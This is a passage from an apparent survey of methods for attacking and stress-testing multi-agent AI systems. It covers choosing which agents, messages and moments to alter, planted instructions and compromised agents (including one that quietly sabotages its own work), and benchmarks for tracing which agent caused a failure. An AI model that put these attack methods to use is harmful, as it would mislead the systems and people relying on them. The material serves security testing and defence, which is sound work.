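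A system can also recover by retrieving lost information again. In one set of website administration tasks, the researchers deleted a table that an agent had just retrieved. In 82 of the 110 runs, the agent later retrieved a table again, and 74 of those runs succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed. Altering the first message in a loop like this may have no effect, while the same change to the last message would cause a failure.

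Even two separate senders may offer little protection. *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a system in which two expert agents send a summariser internal numerical states instead of text. Attacking either expert's channel produced nearly as much harmful behaviour as attacking both.

Altering one channel at a time can also miss a weakness when either of two channels is enough for the right decision, just as leave-one-out can with agents. If two low-scoring channels carry the same information to the same receiver, a tester should try altering both at once before ruling them out.

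### Are well-connected agents strong or weak targets?

MESA lowers the score of channels with well-connected endpoints, yet Abedini and colleagues found that the hub was the best position for an attacker in groups that share opinions. These results are compatible because the attacks differ. A compromised hub can send the same false claim over all of its outgoing channels, whereas Li and colleagues changed one channel and did not compromise the hub.

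The six-agent star from the earlier section on position can show the difference. As before, honest agents start at belief 0 and give a weight of 0.8 to what they hear. If the tester alters only the channel from the hub to one leaf, that leaf hears nothing else and settles at 0.80. The honest hub, with belief h, hears this leaf and four others, which each settle at 0.8h:

h = 0.8 × (0.80 + 4 × 0.8h)/5 = 0.128 + 0.512h,

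so h = 0.26. The same method gives the other cases:

| What the tester controls | Agents that hear the false claim directly | Other honest agents |
|---|---|---|
| The hub | All five leaves: 0.80 | None |
| One channel from the hub to a leaf | That leaf: 0.80 | Hub: 0.26; other leaves: 0.21 |
| One channel from a leaf to the hub | Hub: 0.33 | All five leaves: 0.26 |
| One channel in a fully connected group | The receiver: 0.22 | The other five: 0.10 |

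The hub agent is by far the strongest target because the leaves receive messages from no one else. Abedini and colleagues prove that, for this reason, the hub's influence on the leaves doesn't depend on how much attention they give it. MESA's target in-degree measure likewise rates a receiver with few sources as easier to mislead. When the tester alters one channel, the leaf with a single source moves to 0.80, while the hub with five sources moves only to 0.33.

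Which single channel does more damage when altered depends on which agent makes the decision. If failure means that one leaf acts on a false belief, the tester should alter the channel to that leaf. If the hub gives the final answer, a false report from a leaf moves the hub slightly further (to 0.33) than a false message to a leaf does (to 0.26).

Experiments with real frameworks support the result for compromised hubs. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted a false claim in one agent and counted how many agents adopted it. In a star network built with LangGraph, the claim reached 100% of agents when it started at the hub and 9.7% when it started at a leaf. With CrewAI, another framework, the figures were 100% and 15.9%.

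But Xie and colleagues also found that false claims spread quickly through fully connected groups, whereas the mesh was the safest topology for the returns desk in *MESA*. The results probably differ because of what the agents could check. The false claim in Xie and colleagues' test was a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source, and the agents apparently had nothing that contradicted it, so more connections only gave them more copies. In the mesh version of the returns desk, the other channels still carried the honest agents' messages, which could contradict the altered one.

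Counting connections is therefore a poor substitute for checking what each message contains. The bank's main orchestrator receives reports from three coordinators, so it appears fairly well protected by MESA's degree measures. But the safeguard coordinator reports on devices, past fraud and policy, and the action coordinator reports on the actions themselves. Neither can tell the orchestrator whether the customer's birth date matched, so if the verification coordinator's report is false, the orchestrator has no second source for that fact.

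## Choosing victims, messages and moments in teams trained by reinforcement learning

Before language-model agents were common, researchers studied how to choose attack targets in teams trained by reinforcement learning. Each agent is usually a small neural network that receives an observation, such as the positions of nearby vehicles, and chooses an action, such as stop or go. The team repeats a simulated task many times and receives a numerical reward for the results, and training adjusts the networks to increase that reward. The resulting rule for choosing actions is called the agent's policy. Such teams could control drone swarms, traffic signals and the voltage in power grids.

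A tester has two advantages with these teams: simulated runs take little compute, so the tester can do thousands of them, and a tester with access to the networks can compute gradients, which show how much an output would change if one input number changed slightly. The tester can therefore treat selection as an optimisation problem and search for the agents, messages and moments where an attack lowers the team's reward most within a fixed budget. The drop in reward replaces the attack success rate as the measure of success. Researchers call an agent the victim if the tester alters what that agent observes or receives.

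### Victim choice as a mathematical programme

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking c-MARL More Effectively*, made an early attempt with simulated robots in which each leg or joint is a separate agent. Their method, c-MBA, slightly alters what the victims observe. They first trained a model f to predict the robot's next state from its current state s and the agents' actions a. They also picked a failure state, such as a forward speed of zero for a robot that is supposed to run. At each step, the tester looks for the victims and the alterations Δs that bring the predicted next state closest to failure:

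min distance(f(s, a), s_fail), with aᵢ = πᵢ(sᵢ + wᵢΔsᵢ), wᵢ = 0 or 1, and Σ wᵢ = k.

Here πᵢ is agent i's policy, and wᵢ is 1 if the tester attacks that agent and 0 if not. Each alteration also has a maximum size.

This is a mixed-integer programme, in which some unknowns can take any value in a range and others must be whole numbers. It is hard to solve because gradient methods rely on small adjustments, and an agent is either attacked or left alone. Pham and colleagues therefore let each wᵢ take any value from 0 to 1, used another small neural network to set these values, and attacked the k agents with the highest values.

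On a running robot with six agents, this selection reduced the reward by 33% more than attacking fixed victims, 80% more than attacking random ones and 35% more than a greedy method. The greedy method tried every set of victims at each step and kept the one that brought the predicted next state closest to failure. In most tests, random and greedy choices did worse than attacking the best fixed victims throughout.

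The greedy result is a little surprising because the greedy method searches the possible victims more thoroughly than c-MBA does. It suggests that getting close to failure in the next step only imperfectly predicts the damage over a whole run. When the same robot had only two agents, c-MBA's selection did about as well as random choice.

### Finding a coalition among hundreds of agents

Larger teams need a different method. There are about 4.4 billion ways to choose 8 agents out of 64, and the tester also has to work out how each group could do the most damage. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied teams of 50 to 400 agents, in which the attacker takes full control of a coalition at the start of a run and keeps it until the end. They write the problem as one minimisation inside another:

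min over K, with |K| = k, of [min over π_α of J(π_α, π_β)].

J is the team's expected reward, K is the coalition, π_α is the policy that the compromised agents follow, and π_β is the team's normal policy. The inner minimisation finds the most harmful behaviour for a given coalition, and the outer one finds the most harmful coalition. Solving the inner problem requires training an attack policy, which takes several hours per coalition.

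The outer problem is also NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case efficiently. The proof compares it to choosing k agents that together cover as many tasks as possible. Two agents may each cover many tasks, but the second adds little if they cover the same ones.

#### Estimating the damage without training an attack

Their method, Vulnerable Agent Identification (VAI), separates the two problems by estimating the worst case from ordinary runs. The researchers recorded 100 runs without an attack and used them to learn Q, the long-term reward to expect from each action. They then estimated how much reward an agent would receive under attack by subtracting a penalty at each step:

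penalty = (εᵢ + ξ + εᵢξ) × ‖Q‖.

Here εᵢ is the attacker's degree of control over agent i, from 0 to 1, and ξ is the average of these values across the team. ‖Q‖ is the size of the agent's action values. If the attacker fully controls 8 of 64 agents, ξ is 0.125, and the multiplier is 1 + 0.125 + 0.125 = 1.25 for a compromised agent and 0.125 for an honest one. The multiplier is applied to ‖Q‖, so agents with more reward at stake receive larger penalties.

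The simpler version of VAI builds the coalition greedily. At each step, it adds the remaining agent that causes the largest predicted drop in the team's value. Choosing 8 agents from 64 takes 64 + 63 + … + 57 = 484 predictions. This took less than a second, after about an hour of learning the values. A second version uses reinforcement learning to plan the whole sequence of choices.

The estimates predicted the results well when Li, Mao and colleagues trained real attacks on selected coalitions. The correlation was 0.97 in a simulated battle and 0.91 in a task where taxis have to match demand.

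#### How much the selection helped

One of the two VAI versions did the most damage in 17 of 18 tasks, compared with five other ways of choosing a coalition. These are some of the team's rewards in the battle task, where a lower number means a more harmful attack:

| Agents | Compromised | Random | Most connected | VAI, greedy | VAI, planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8 | 298 | 305 | 288 | 282 |
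| 64 | 16 | 97 | 94 | 72 | 78 |
| 144 | 18 | 731 | 693 | 611 | 505 |
| 144 | 36 | 250 | 141 | 86 | 86 |

The differences in the first row are small compared with the variation between repeated experiments, so they could be due to chance. The planned version's advantage with 18 compromised agents is much clearer. In the one task where VAI was outperformed, with 100 taxis and 16 compromised agents, the planned version did no better than random choice.

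The "most connected" column uses degree centrality, with a link between any two agents that can see each other. In the battle, agents in the middle of the crowd have many neighbours, but those at the front do most of the fighting. In the taxi task, agents near the centre of the map earn more reward because most ride requests come from there. Degree centrality beat random choice in all six taxi tasks, perhaps because the best-connected taxis were also in the busiest places. A tester who knows only the graph can't tell whether the best-connected agents are also the most important to the task.

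VAI also can't represent a pair like the bank's identity and device-trust agents, which are dangerous because of what they do together. In its formula, an agent's value depends on the share of the team that the attacker controls, but not on which teammates are in that share. This simplification is more reasonable for a swarm of similar agents than for an organisation with specialised checks.

### Changing the victim during a run

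A fixed coalition may not suit every moment. A football player near the ball matters more than one at the other end of the pitch, and seconds later the reverse may be true. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a method called AdapAM that can choose a new victim at every step.

AdapAM also chooses the action the victim should take. One network picks an agent based on the current state, and a second picks a harmful action for that agent. Both are trained by reinforcement learning, with the team's loss as their reward. Choosing the agent first makes the search smaller than considering every combination of agent and action at once.

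The tester doesn't need access to the inside of the team's networks. Chen and colleagues trained proxy agents on records of the real agents' observations and actions, then used the proxies' gradients to work out how to alter the victim's observation. However, the method assumes the tester can override agents' actions while training the selection policy. This is easy in a simulator but would be a strong assumption about an outside attacker.

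In one StarCraft battle, the team won every game when it wasn't attacked and none when AdapAM attacked one agent at each step. It won 32% of games when the attack used a fixed victim, and 6% when random noise affected every agent's observations. In the two largest StarCraft battles, disturbing all the agents did slightly more damage than AdapAM. These comparisons don't show how much of AdapAM's advantage comes from choosing the victim, because the method also chooses the action and uses a different kind of alteration.

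#### Attacking the agents that help

Teammates may also compensate for an attack. In *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) noticed that when they attacked one agent in a StarCraft battle, others moved to guard or heal it. Their method attacks a random agent first, then the teammates whose preferred actions would change most in response.

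The method also plans when to start the attack. A model predicts the next 20 steps and estimates the total loss from starting at each one, including the loss from later attacks on the helpers. Suppose the team would lose 5 points immediately and 1 point afterwards if the attack started at one moment, but 3 points immediately and 4 afterwards if it started at another. The method favours the second moment because the total loss is 7 points rather than 6, although the first causes a larger immediate loss. Lee and colleagues use these attacks mainly to train teams that recover better.

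Help from teammates is one more reason why leave-one-out can undervalue an agent.

### A score for every message

Unlike these methods, the one in *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) chooses between individual messages, in teams whose agents send each other lists of numbers. The attacker alters up to k of the messages that one victim receives, and may attack at only some steps. The tester must therefore choose which messages to alter, which agent to mislead and when to do it.

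All three choices use the same score. The tester first defines a loss, a number that rises as the attack gets closer to its aim. The score for the message from agent j to agent i is

P(i, j) = Σ |∂L/∂m|,

where L is the loss and the sum covers every number m in the message. Each term measures how much the loss would change if that number changed slightly. For example, if a message contains two numbers with gradients of 0.5 and −0.4, its score is 0.9. Without the absolute values the two would nearly cancel out, even though the tester could exploit both by raising one number and lowering the other.

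For each possible victim, the tester keeps the k highest-scoring messages and adds up their scores. The victim is the agent with the largest sum, and the tester attacks only if that sum exceeds a threshold φ. Suppose three agents each receive three messages, with these invented scores:

| Receiver | Message scores | Sum if k = 1 | Sum if k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
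| B | 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| C | 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The tester would choose A if only one message could be altered, but B is the better choice for two. If φ is 1.05, the tester attacks B at this step but waits at the next if B's sum falls to 0.8 and no other agent has a higher sum.

These scores describe the effect of very small changes. Real attacks make larger changes, and a network may respond differently to them, so the scores only estimate what an attack will achieve.

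#### What the attack aims for

Standen and colleagues tried three versions of the loss. The usual untargeted loss rises as the victim becomes less likely to take its preferred action. The maximum loss rises as the victim becomes more likely to take the action it rates worst. The weighted loss covers every action but gives more weight to those the victim rates further below its preferred action.

Suppose a victim rates three actions at 10, 9.9 and 2. An untargeted attack succeeds if the victim switches from the first to the second, even though the team loses only 0.1 points. The weighted loss weights the other two actions by their gaps from the best one, 0.1 and 8, so the third action gets almost 99% of the weight. Getting the victim to choose the third action may be harder, but it would do much more damage.

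### Changing an action is different from causing harm

The clearest evidence comes from a simulated road network with four junctions and up to 20 vehicles. Each vehicle has only two actions, stop and go. A collision costs the team 10 points, and each step that a vehicle spends on the road costs 0.01. Standen and colleagues compared their attacks with older rules for choosing the victim and the moment. These are results at the lowest attack rate, with attacks in about a quarter of the steps:

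| Attack | Victim's action changed | Collisions per run | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.14 | −28.2 |
| Max-min ratio | 100% | 0.17 | −29.1 |
| Strategically timed | 96% | 8.08 | −110.5 |
| Weighted loss | 99% | 13.55 | −169.8 |

A tester who counted changed actions would have ranked the least harmful attack first. The max-min ratio rule changed the victim's action every time but did almost no harm, probably because it chose moments when an extra stop caused only a short delay. The weighted-loss attack changed slightly fewer actions but caused about 80 times as many collisions.

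On a smaller road network with one junction, the same rule again changed every action but barely lowered the reward, from −1.33 to −1.42. The strategically timed attack changed 23% of actions and lowered the reward to −2.78.

#### Why the loss made such a difference

Standen and colleagues also tested parts of their method separately. Nearly all the gain came from the weighted loss. With that loss, attacking randomly chosen messages gave a reward of −164.2, close to the −169.8 with ranked messages. With ranked messages and the untargeted loss, the attack was much weaker, giving a reward of −31.1.

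This is odd at first, because a vehicle with two actions has only one alternative to its preferred action. The weighted loss can't be steering it towards a worse one. But the loss also affects the score, and therefore which vehicle the tester attacks and when. Let p be the probability that the method assigns to the victim's preferred action, and let g be the message's effect on the gap in value between the two actions. The formulas then simplify to

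untargeted score = (1 − p) × g and weighted score = p × g.

If the vehicle is almost evenly split between its options, with p = 0.5, the two scores are equal. If it is very likely to stop, with p = 0.99, the untargeted score is 0.01g and the weighted score is 0.99g. The untargeted loss therefore gives higher scores to moments when the choice matters little, and the weighted loss to moments when a mistake would do a lot of harm. This probably explains much of the gap between −31.1 and −169.8. It also fits the result for the strategically timed rule, which picks moments with a large difference between the best and worst actions.

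More frequent attacks did not always do more harm. As the attack rate rose from about 25% to 50% and then 75%, the reward under the weighted-loss attack fell from −169.8 to −210.6, then rose to −190.4. The strategically timed attack did more harm at each higher rate and lowered the reward to −261.1, the worst result of all. The best rule for choosing moments therefore depends on how many moments the tester can attack.

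#### When the reward hides the harm

Reward can also be the wrong measure of an attack's success. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) studied teams that have to complete a task while keeping a separate safety cost low. The attacks raised the safety cost but left the task reward about the same, so a tester who looked only at the reward would have concluded that they had failed.

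They chose the victims at random so that the selection would not exaggerate the effect of the attack. They also proved an upper limit on the added safety cost. The limit grows in proportion to the size of the alterations but with the square of the number of compromised agents, so going from two compromised agents to four quadruples it. The actual harm may be far smaller than this limit.

### Attacks that did little, and attacks that helped

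Standen and colleagues tested 30 scenarios, combining five environments, two ways of communicating and three attack rates. Their full method had the greatest effect in half of them. In that half, it beat the older attacks by an average of 42%, according to a shorter version of the paper. Ranking messages did about as well as choosing them at random, or better, in 29 scenarios, but many of these were near ties.

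The method worked best when agents shared everything they observed. It was much weaker against RIAL, a system in which agents learn their own code for communicating and send one of four messages, each made of two numbers. On the large road network, the weighted-loss attack changed at most 2% of the victims' actions in RIAL teams. Rewards stayed between −25.0 and −27.1, compared with −25.8 without an attack.

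The max-min ratio rule failed on the same roads for a different reason. When vehicles shared their observations, the rule's attacks changed their actions but not the outcome, whereas the attacks on RIAL rarely changed an action. A tester who records only the reward can't distinguish these cases. The RIAL team might still be vulnerable to larger alterations, or to an attacker who replaces one valid message with another. Standen and colleagues suggest that a RIAL agent could defend itself against small alterations by replacing any invalid message with the nearest valid one.

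Some attacks improved performance. In a navigation task with shared observations, the reward rose from 1.56 to 2.04 under the strategically timed attack at the lowest rate. Standen and colleagues think the team had settled into good but not optimal habits, so forcing a different action sometimes led to a better one. Injected errors also improved results in some of the language-model debates described earlier.

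The weighted and maximum losses rely on the victim's estimates of which actions are bad. If those estimates are wrong, the tester may push the victim towards a good action and away from a poor one. Scores based on such estimates are most reliable for well-trained teams, and a tester should check the chosen attacks by running them.

Timing was also hard to control. The researchers set their thresholds using runs without an attack, but attacks led the team into situations that were rare in those runs, so the thresholds produced more or fewer attacks than intended. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers grouped the results by the actual attack rate.

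### What carries over to language-model agents

The three choices apply just as well to agents that exchange text. In the bank, a tester who wants a fraudulent password reset might separate them like this:

| Choice | Example | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | Mislead the safeguard coordinator | Mislead the main orchestrator |
| Message | Alter the device-trust report | Alter the policy report |
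| Moment | Alter the first report | Alter the reply when the coordinator asks again |

Changing the victim, message or moment one at a time shows which choice made the difference, but published tests of language-model agents often change more than one at once. For example, when He, Lin and colleagues moved their interception from the second speaker to the third, they changed both the victim and the moment.

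Timing deserves more attention than it has received in these systems. Xu and colleagues' Shapley-based method picks agents for a whole run, and MESA ranks channels without distinguishing early messages from late ones. In the traffic task, serious mistakes were possible only at certain moments. The closest equivalent in the bank is probably the moment just before an agent uses a tool that changes an account. A tester can find these moments in the records of ordinary runs.

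The distinction between action and harm also carries over. Liang and colleagues drew a similar distinction by scoring entry agents separately from whole systems.

Gradients are harder to transfer. Companies that sell access to a model usually don't let customers compute them. Even with an open-weight model, a gradient describes a tiny numerical change that may not correspond to any word. The score from Standen and colleagues would fit better in systems whose agents exchange internal numerical states instead of text. For ordinary messages, a tester can measure influence with MESA's blanking probe, but this takes extra runs for every channel.

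The other difference is how many runs testers can collect. Pham and colleagues recorded a million simulated steps for each robot, but a language model may take several seconds per step. At five seconds a step, a million steps would take 58 days without parallel runs. The 100 ordinary runs that VAI uses would be practical for most language-model systems, but VAI also needs a numerical reward throughout each run. The bank has no obvious equivalent, because it finds out at the end whether the right customer got the new password, and its records don't assign a value to each report along the way.

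## Finding the responsible agent in a recorded failure

The methods so far predict where a system is weak. Once a run has failed, a tester can also work backwards through its trace to find which agent was responsible. Developers need the answer to decide what to fix, and a tester can use it to choose what to attack next.

The examples below use an invented failure at the bank. Someone posing as a customer asks for a password reset, having already altered the bank's record of the customer's known devices. The attacker has not compromised any agent. In simplified form, the trace looks like this:

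| Step | Agent | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Main orchestrator | Asked for checks on the request |
| 2 | Identity | Looked up a phone number that did not match, but reported a match |
| 3 | Device trust | Read the false record and reported a known device |
| 4 | Activity | Reported suspicious recovery attempts and advised refusal |
| 5 | Verification coordinator | Passed on the identity approval and the warning |
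| 6 | Safeguard coordinator | Passed on the device report |
| 7 | Main orchestrator | Decided to go ahead |
| 8 | Account access | Reset the password |

### The decisive error

Most work on this problem uses a definition from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Let Z(τ) be 1 if the run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Suppose agent i made a mistake at step t. Correct that step, keep everything before it, let the later steps adjust to the correction, and call the new run τ′. The mistake is a decisive error if

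Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0.

The task is to name both the agent responsible for the failure and the step at which it made the decisive error. When a run contains several decisive errors, Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest.

In the bank example, the orchestrator would probably have refused the reset if the identity agent had reported the mismatch at step 2. It could also have heeded the warning at step 7 and refused then. Both errors are therefore decisive, but under the definition only the identity agent is responsible, because its error came first. The device-trust agent made no error, given the record it had.

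### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang and colleagues built the Who&When benchmark from 184 failed attempts to answer real-world questions, many of which required searching the web or reading files. In 126 of them, an algorithm assembled a team of agents for the question, and the run lasted at most ten steps. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-built system, and lasted between 5 and 130 steps.

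Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the runs. Each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, and the group settled these by discussion. The experts did not rerun the systems with the errors corrected, so the labels are judgements about what would have happened. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) notes that several later benchmarks also rely on judgement.

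The first scores were low. With GPT-4o as the judge, the best method named the right agent in 53.5% of runs, and the best accuracy for naming the right step was 14.2%. On the Magentic-One runs, the best step accuracy was 8.8%. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that always naming the last step would have been right in 12% of those runs.

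Two papers from October 2026 report some of the best results since then. Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, examine how agents use each other's messages. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, trace how an error spreads through a run, using a method called EMFA. These are the percentages of correct answers when the judge did not know the right answer to the original question:

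| Method | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step | Generated teams: agent | Generated teams: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o reads the whole log (2025) | 53.4 | 3.5 | 51.1 | 13.5 |
| Jev reads the whole log (2026) | 50.0 | 24.1 | 64.3 | 50.0 |
| BLADE, using Jev | 58.6 | 31.0 | 66.7 | 54.0 |
| EMFA, using GPT-4o | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |

Jev is a model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers. Just having it read the whole log accounts for most of BLADE's improvement over the 2025 step scores. EMFA did well with the older GPT-4o, so its procedure must explain much of its gain. However, EMFA's step accuracy for the generated teams fell to about 40% with three newer models, perhaps because Liao and colleagues had developed its prompts with GPT-4o.

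The step scores of BLADE and EMFA on Magentic-One differ by about one run out of 58. Even these methods choose the wrong step in about two thirds of the longer runs and about half of the short ones.

### Asking a model to read the log

The simplest approach is to give a language model the log and ask which agent and step caused the failure. Zhang and colleagues tried three versions, in which the model read the whole log at once, read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake, or repeatedly decided which half of the log contained the error. Reading the whole log at once was best for finding the agent, while reading one step at a time was usually best for finding the step.

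On the Magentic-One runs, reading everything at once used about 17,000 tokens per run, halving the log used 35,000, and reading step by step used 88,000. A combined method that chose the agent first and then searched its steps raised step accuracy to 12.3% but used 149,000 tokens. Step accuracy for all three basic methods fell to nearly zero on the longest logs.

In the bank example, a judge reading the log step by step would probably stop at the identity agent if the log included the phone number the agent had looked up. The judge would then never reach the warning that the orchestrator overrode. If the log contained only messages between agents, the identity agent's report would look normal, and the judge might blame the orchestrator for going ahead or the account-access agent for resetting the password.

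A judge can detect some mistakes only by comparing several agents' messages. For example, the orchestrator's decision looks wrong only when read alongside the activity agent's correct warning. *VerifyMAS* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts with a list of possible errors instead of a list of agents. Its model classifies each error as supported, contradicted or left uncertain by the whole run, and then identifies the agent or agents responsible.

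Reading the record of a finished run, in any order, produces an opinion about which agent was responsible. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that such a label cannot show whether something caused the failure or merely happened in the same run.

### Tracing which messages agents relied on

Guo and colleagues add evidence about how information moved between agents. BLADE works in three stages:

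1. For each event in the log, Jev estimates which earlier event it depended on, repeated, contradicted or repaired.
2. BLADE selects up to two likely sources for each event and checks how the receiving agent used them. The agent may have used the source correctly, introduced an error, passed on an existing error or repaired one.
3. Jev reads the whole log again, together with these findings, and chooses the decisive step. It can choose a step that the checks did not flag.

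At the bank, BLADE should flag step 2, where the identity agent misreported the phone number, and step 7, where the orchestrator went ahead despite having the warning. The account-access agent only acted on the orchestrator's decision. The device-trust agent reported its record accurately, but BLADE also counts accepting unverified information as a possible new error. Whether BLADE flags this agent therefore depends on whether Jev thinks it should have questioned the record.

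BLADE must still choose one step at the end, but its other findings remain available. A developer who sees the flag on step 7 can investigate the ignored warning even if BLADE's final answer blames the identity agent.

The checks seem to matter more than the links. Adding links alone had mixed effects on step accuracy, but then adding the checks raised it by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points in all four groups of runs. The full procedure cost about $1.90 for 1,228 runs.

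EMFA, a method from Liao and colleagues, works backwards from the visible failure to collect the earlier steps whose output contributed to it. It then goes through those steps in order, marking where errors entered, spread or were corrected. It also looks for loops in which agents keep repeating an unsuccessful action. From these it selects up to four candidates and prompts a model to assess whether correcting each one would have made the run succeed.

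In the bank example, EMFA would trace the reset back to the orchestrator's decision and then to the checks. Steps 2 and 7 would be likely candidates for the cause of the failure. Liao and colleagues call the last stage "counterfactual verification", but EMFA never reruns the system, so the result is still a model's prediction.

*CoLFA* (2026) notes that methods that investigate and verify suspicious steps tend to use many more tokens for fairly small gains in accuracy. BLADE is an exception that uses few tokens, at least with Jev.

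### Rerunning the system from a recorded step

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) tests a step by running it again. The tool keeps everything before the step as recorded, lets the agent make a new decision under the same conditions, and continues the run from there. It repeats this many times and measures how often the failure still happens.

In Shah's example, a customer-service agent receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent decides to follow the instruction at one step and calls the refund tool at the next. Someone reading the log might blame the tool call, but the agent had already made its decision.

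Applying this to the bank requires some invented probabilities. Suppose the identity agent wrongly approves the customer in 20% of new attempts. With an identity approval, a trusted device and a warning, the orchestrator goes ahead half the time, but it never does so without the identity approval. All the other agents behave as they did in the recorded run. The results would be:

| Step run again | Runs that end in a reset |
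|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7 | 50% |
| 8 | 100% |

Rerunning step 3 halves the number of resets, even though the device-trust agent gives the same report every time. The number falls because the orchestrator also decides again at step 7. Step 1 similarly looks important because the identity agent runs again after it.

Shah therefore picks the latest step at which a new decision still makes a clear difference. If 10 of 20 reruns at step 7 ended in a reset, the 95% confidence interval would be about 30% to 70%, well below the 100% reset rate at step 8. Shah would then pick step 7, the orchestrator's decision, while the definition in Who&When selects the identity agent at step 2.

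Comparing neighbouring rows shows the effect of fixing each recorded choice. Fixing the identity agent's recorded approval raises the reset rate from 10% to 50%, and also fixing the orchestrator's decision raises it to 100%. Fixing the recorded choices at steps 3 to 6 makes no difference.

This approach can miss a compromised agent. If an attacker had planted an instruction to approve everyone, the identity agent would approve the customer in every rerun. Rerunning step 2 would then lead to a reset 50% of the time, the same rate as rerunning step 3, so the identity agent would not appear responsible. A tester who suspects an attack should replace the agent's report with a correct one or remove the planted text before rerunning the step. Shah's tool supports both changes.

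#### Cost and accuracy of replay

Rerunning each of the eight steps 20 times takes 160 partial runs with a total of 720 agent turns, 90 times as many turns as the original run. The tester also needs a copy of the bank whose accounts and records can be reset each time. Shah used simulated tools and checked the method on two small artificial models with known causes, so its accuracy on real multi-agent systems is unknown.

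A replay can also differ unintentionally from the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states from a benchmark in which tools sometimes fail at random. The restored copies agreed with each other in every case, but they differed from the original run in 9 cases when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 cases when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, and adding it made every copy match the original run.

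These differences never changed the final score, and the test used a fixed program instead of a language model, so they may matter less in practice than the figures suggest. They still show that agreement between copies is not enough, so before changing anything, a tester should rerun the recorded history unaltered and check how often the rerun matches the original.

| Method | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
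| Reading the log | 17,000 to 149,000 tokens per Magentic-One run in 2025 | A model's opinion about the whole run |
| Tracing messages | About 0.15 cents per run for BLADE | Separate opinions about how agents used information, which a developer can check |
| Rerunning steps | 720 agent turns in the bank example, plus a resettable copy of the system | A measured change in how often the failure happens |

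The methods that need less compute can narrow the search. In the bank example, a tester could use BLADE's findings to rerun only steps 2 and 7 and the step after each, which would take 80 partial runs instead of 160.

### BLAME: known faults and exact answers

Inserting faults deliberately is one way to avoid relying on expert opinion. BLAME, a benchmark presented in *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026), does this in two simulated organisations. One is a children's rehabilitation clinic with three AI agents, a robotic walking aid, a patient and a parent. The other is a trading firm with twelve AI agents.

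The clinic has five possible faults, such as the diagnosing doctor misreporting a patient's pain or the walking aid returning false sensor data. The researchers tested each fault alone, nine pairs of faults, and all five together, running each combination ten times. At the trading firm, they inserted one of six faults at a time and ran each 17 times.

An answer counts as correct only if it names exactly the faulty components, including any hardware or people, so a judge can't score well by blaming everyone. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) reports that on another benchmark, Aegis, naming every agent scored 49.2% on a measure that gives partial credit, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When the answer had to match exactly, naming every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

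Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used BLAME to test POIROT, a method in which the system's own agents investigate the failure. In its most accurate version, each agent reviews its own work and the behaviour of the others, then votes privately on what was at fault. These are the shares of exact answers:

| Organisation | Model | Single judge | Independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.3% | 63.3% |
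| Clinic | GPT-OSS 120B | 32.0% | 46.7% |
| Clinic | GPT-OSS 20B | 12.7% | 30.7% |
| Trading firm | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.9% | 85.3% |
| Trading firm | GPT-OSS 120B | 33.3% | 83.3% |
| Trading firm | GPT-OSS 20B | 40.2% | 66.7% |

The comparison favours POIROT because its vote count uses the true number of faults. If the clinic has two faults, POIROT returns the two components with the most support, so it chooses among only 21 possible pairs of the clinic's seven components, while the single judge has to choose from 128 possible sets. An investigator of a real failure would not know how many faults to look for.

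Faults were much harder to identify when a run had more than one. In a longer version of POIROT, with discussion between the agents, DeepSeek was right in 68% of the clinic's single-fault runs and 29% of the runs with multiple faults. The single judge was right in 32% and 10%, respectively.

Discussion between agents often made the answers worse. At the trading firm, letting agents read each other's assessments before voting lowered accuracy by 49 percentage points with two of the three models. Many agents had noticed that a data feed contained financial results from after the simulated date. This was harmless, but after reading each other's reports, they also voted for the analyst who used the feed, who often received as many votes as the real culprit.

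Independent voting uses roughly 5 to 23 times as many tokens as a single judge. It also has a weakness in an attack, because a compromised agent gets a vote. The tester should either restore that agent to its normal state before asking it what happened or leave out its vote.

### How well the benchmarks fit safety failures

Who&When and many later methods focus on ordinary mistakes in answering questions. In *Who Broke the System?*, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) treat tracing an attack as a separate problem. They argue that attacks often leave detectable traces, while ordinary failures build up from small missteps. That may be true of some attacks, but a compromised agent that gives plausible reports could leave very few traces.

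The trading firm in BLAME includes such a case, an agent that is supposed to argue for an investment but quietly undermines its own argument. The longer version of POIROT identified that agent in only 3 of 51 runs. Faults such as an invented corporate scandal were much easier to locate.

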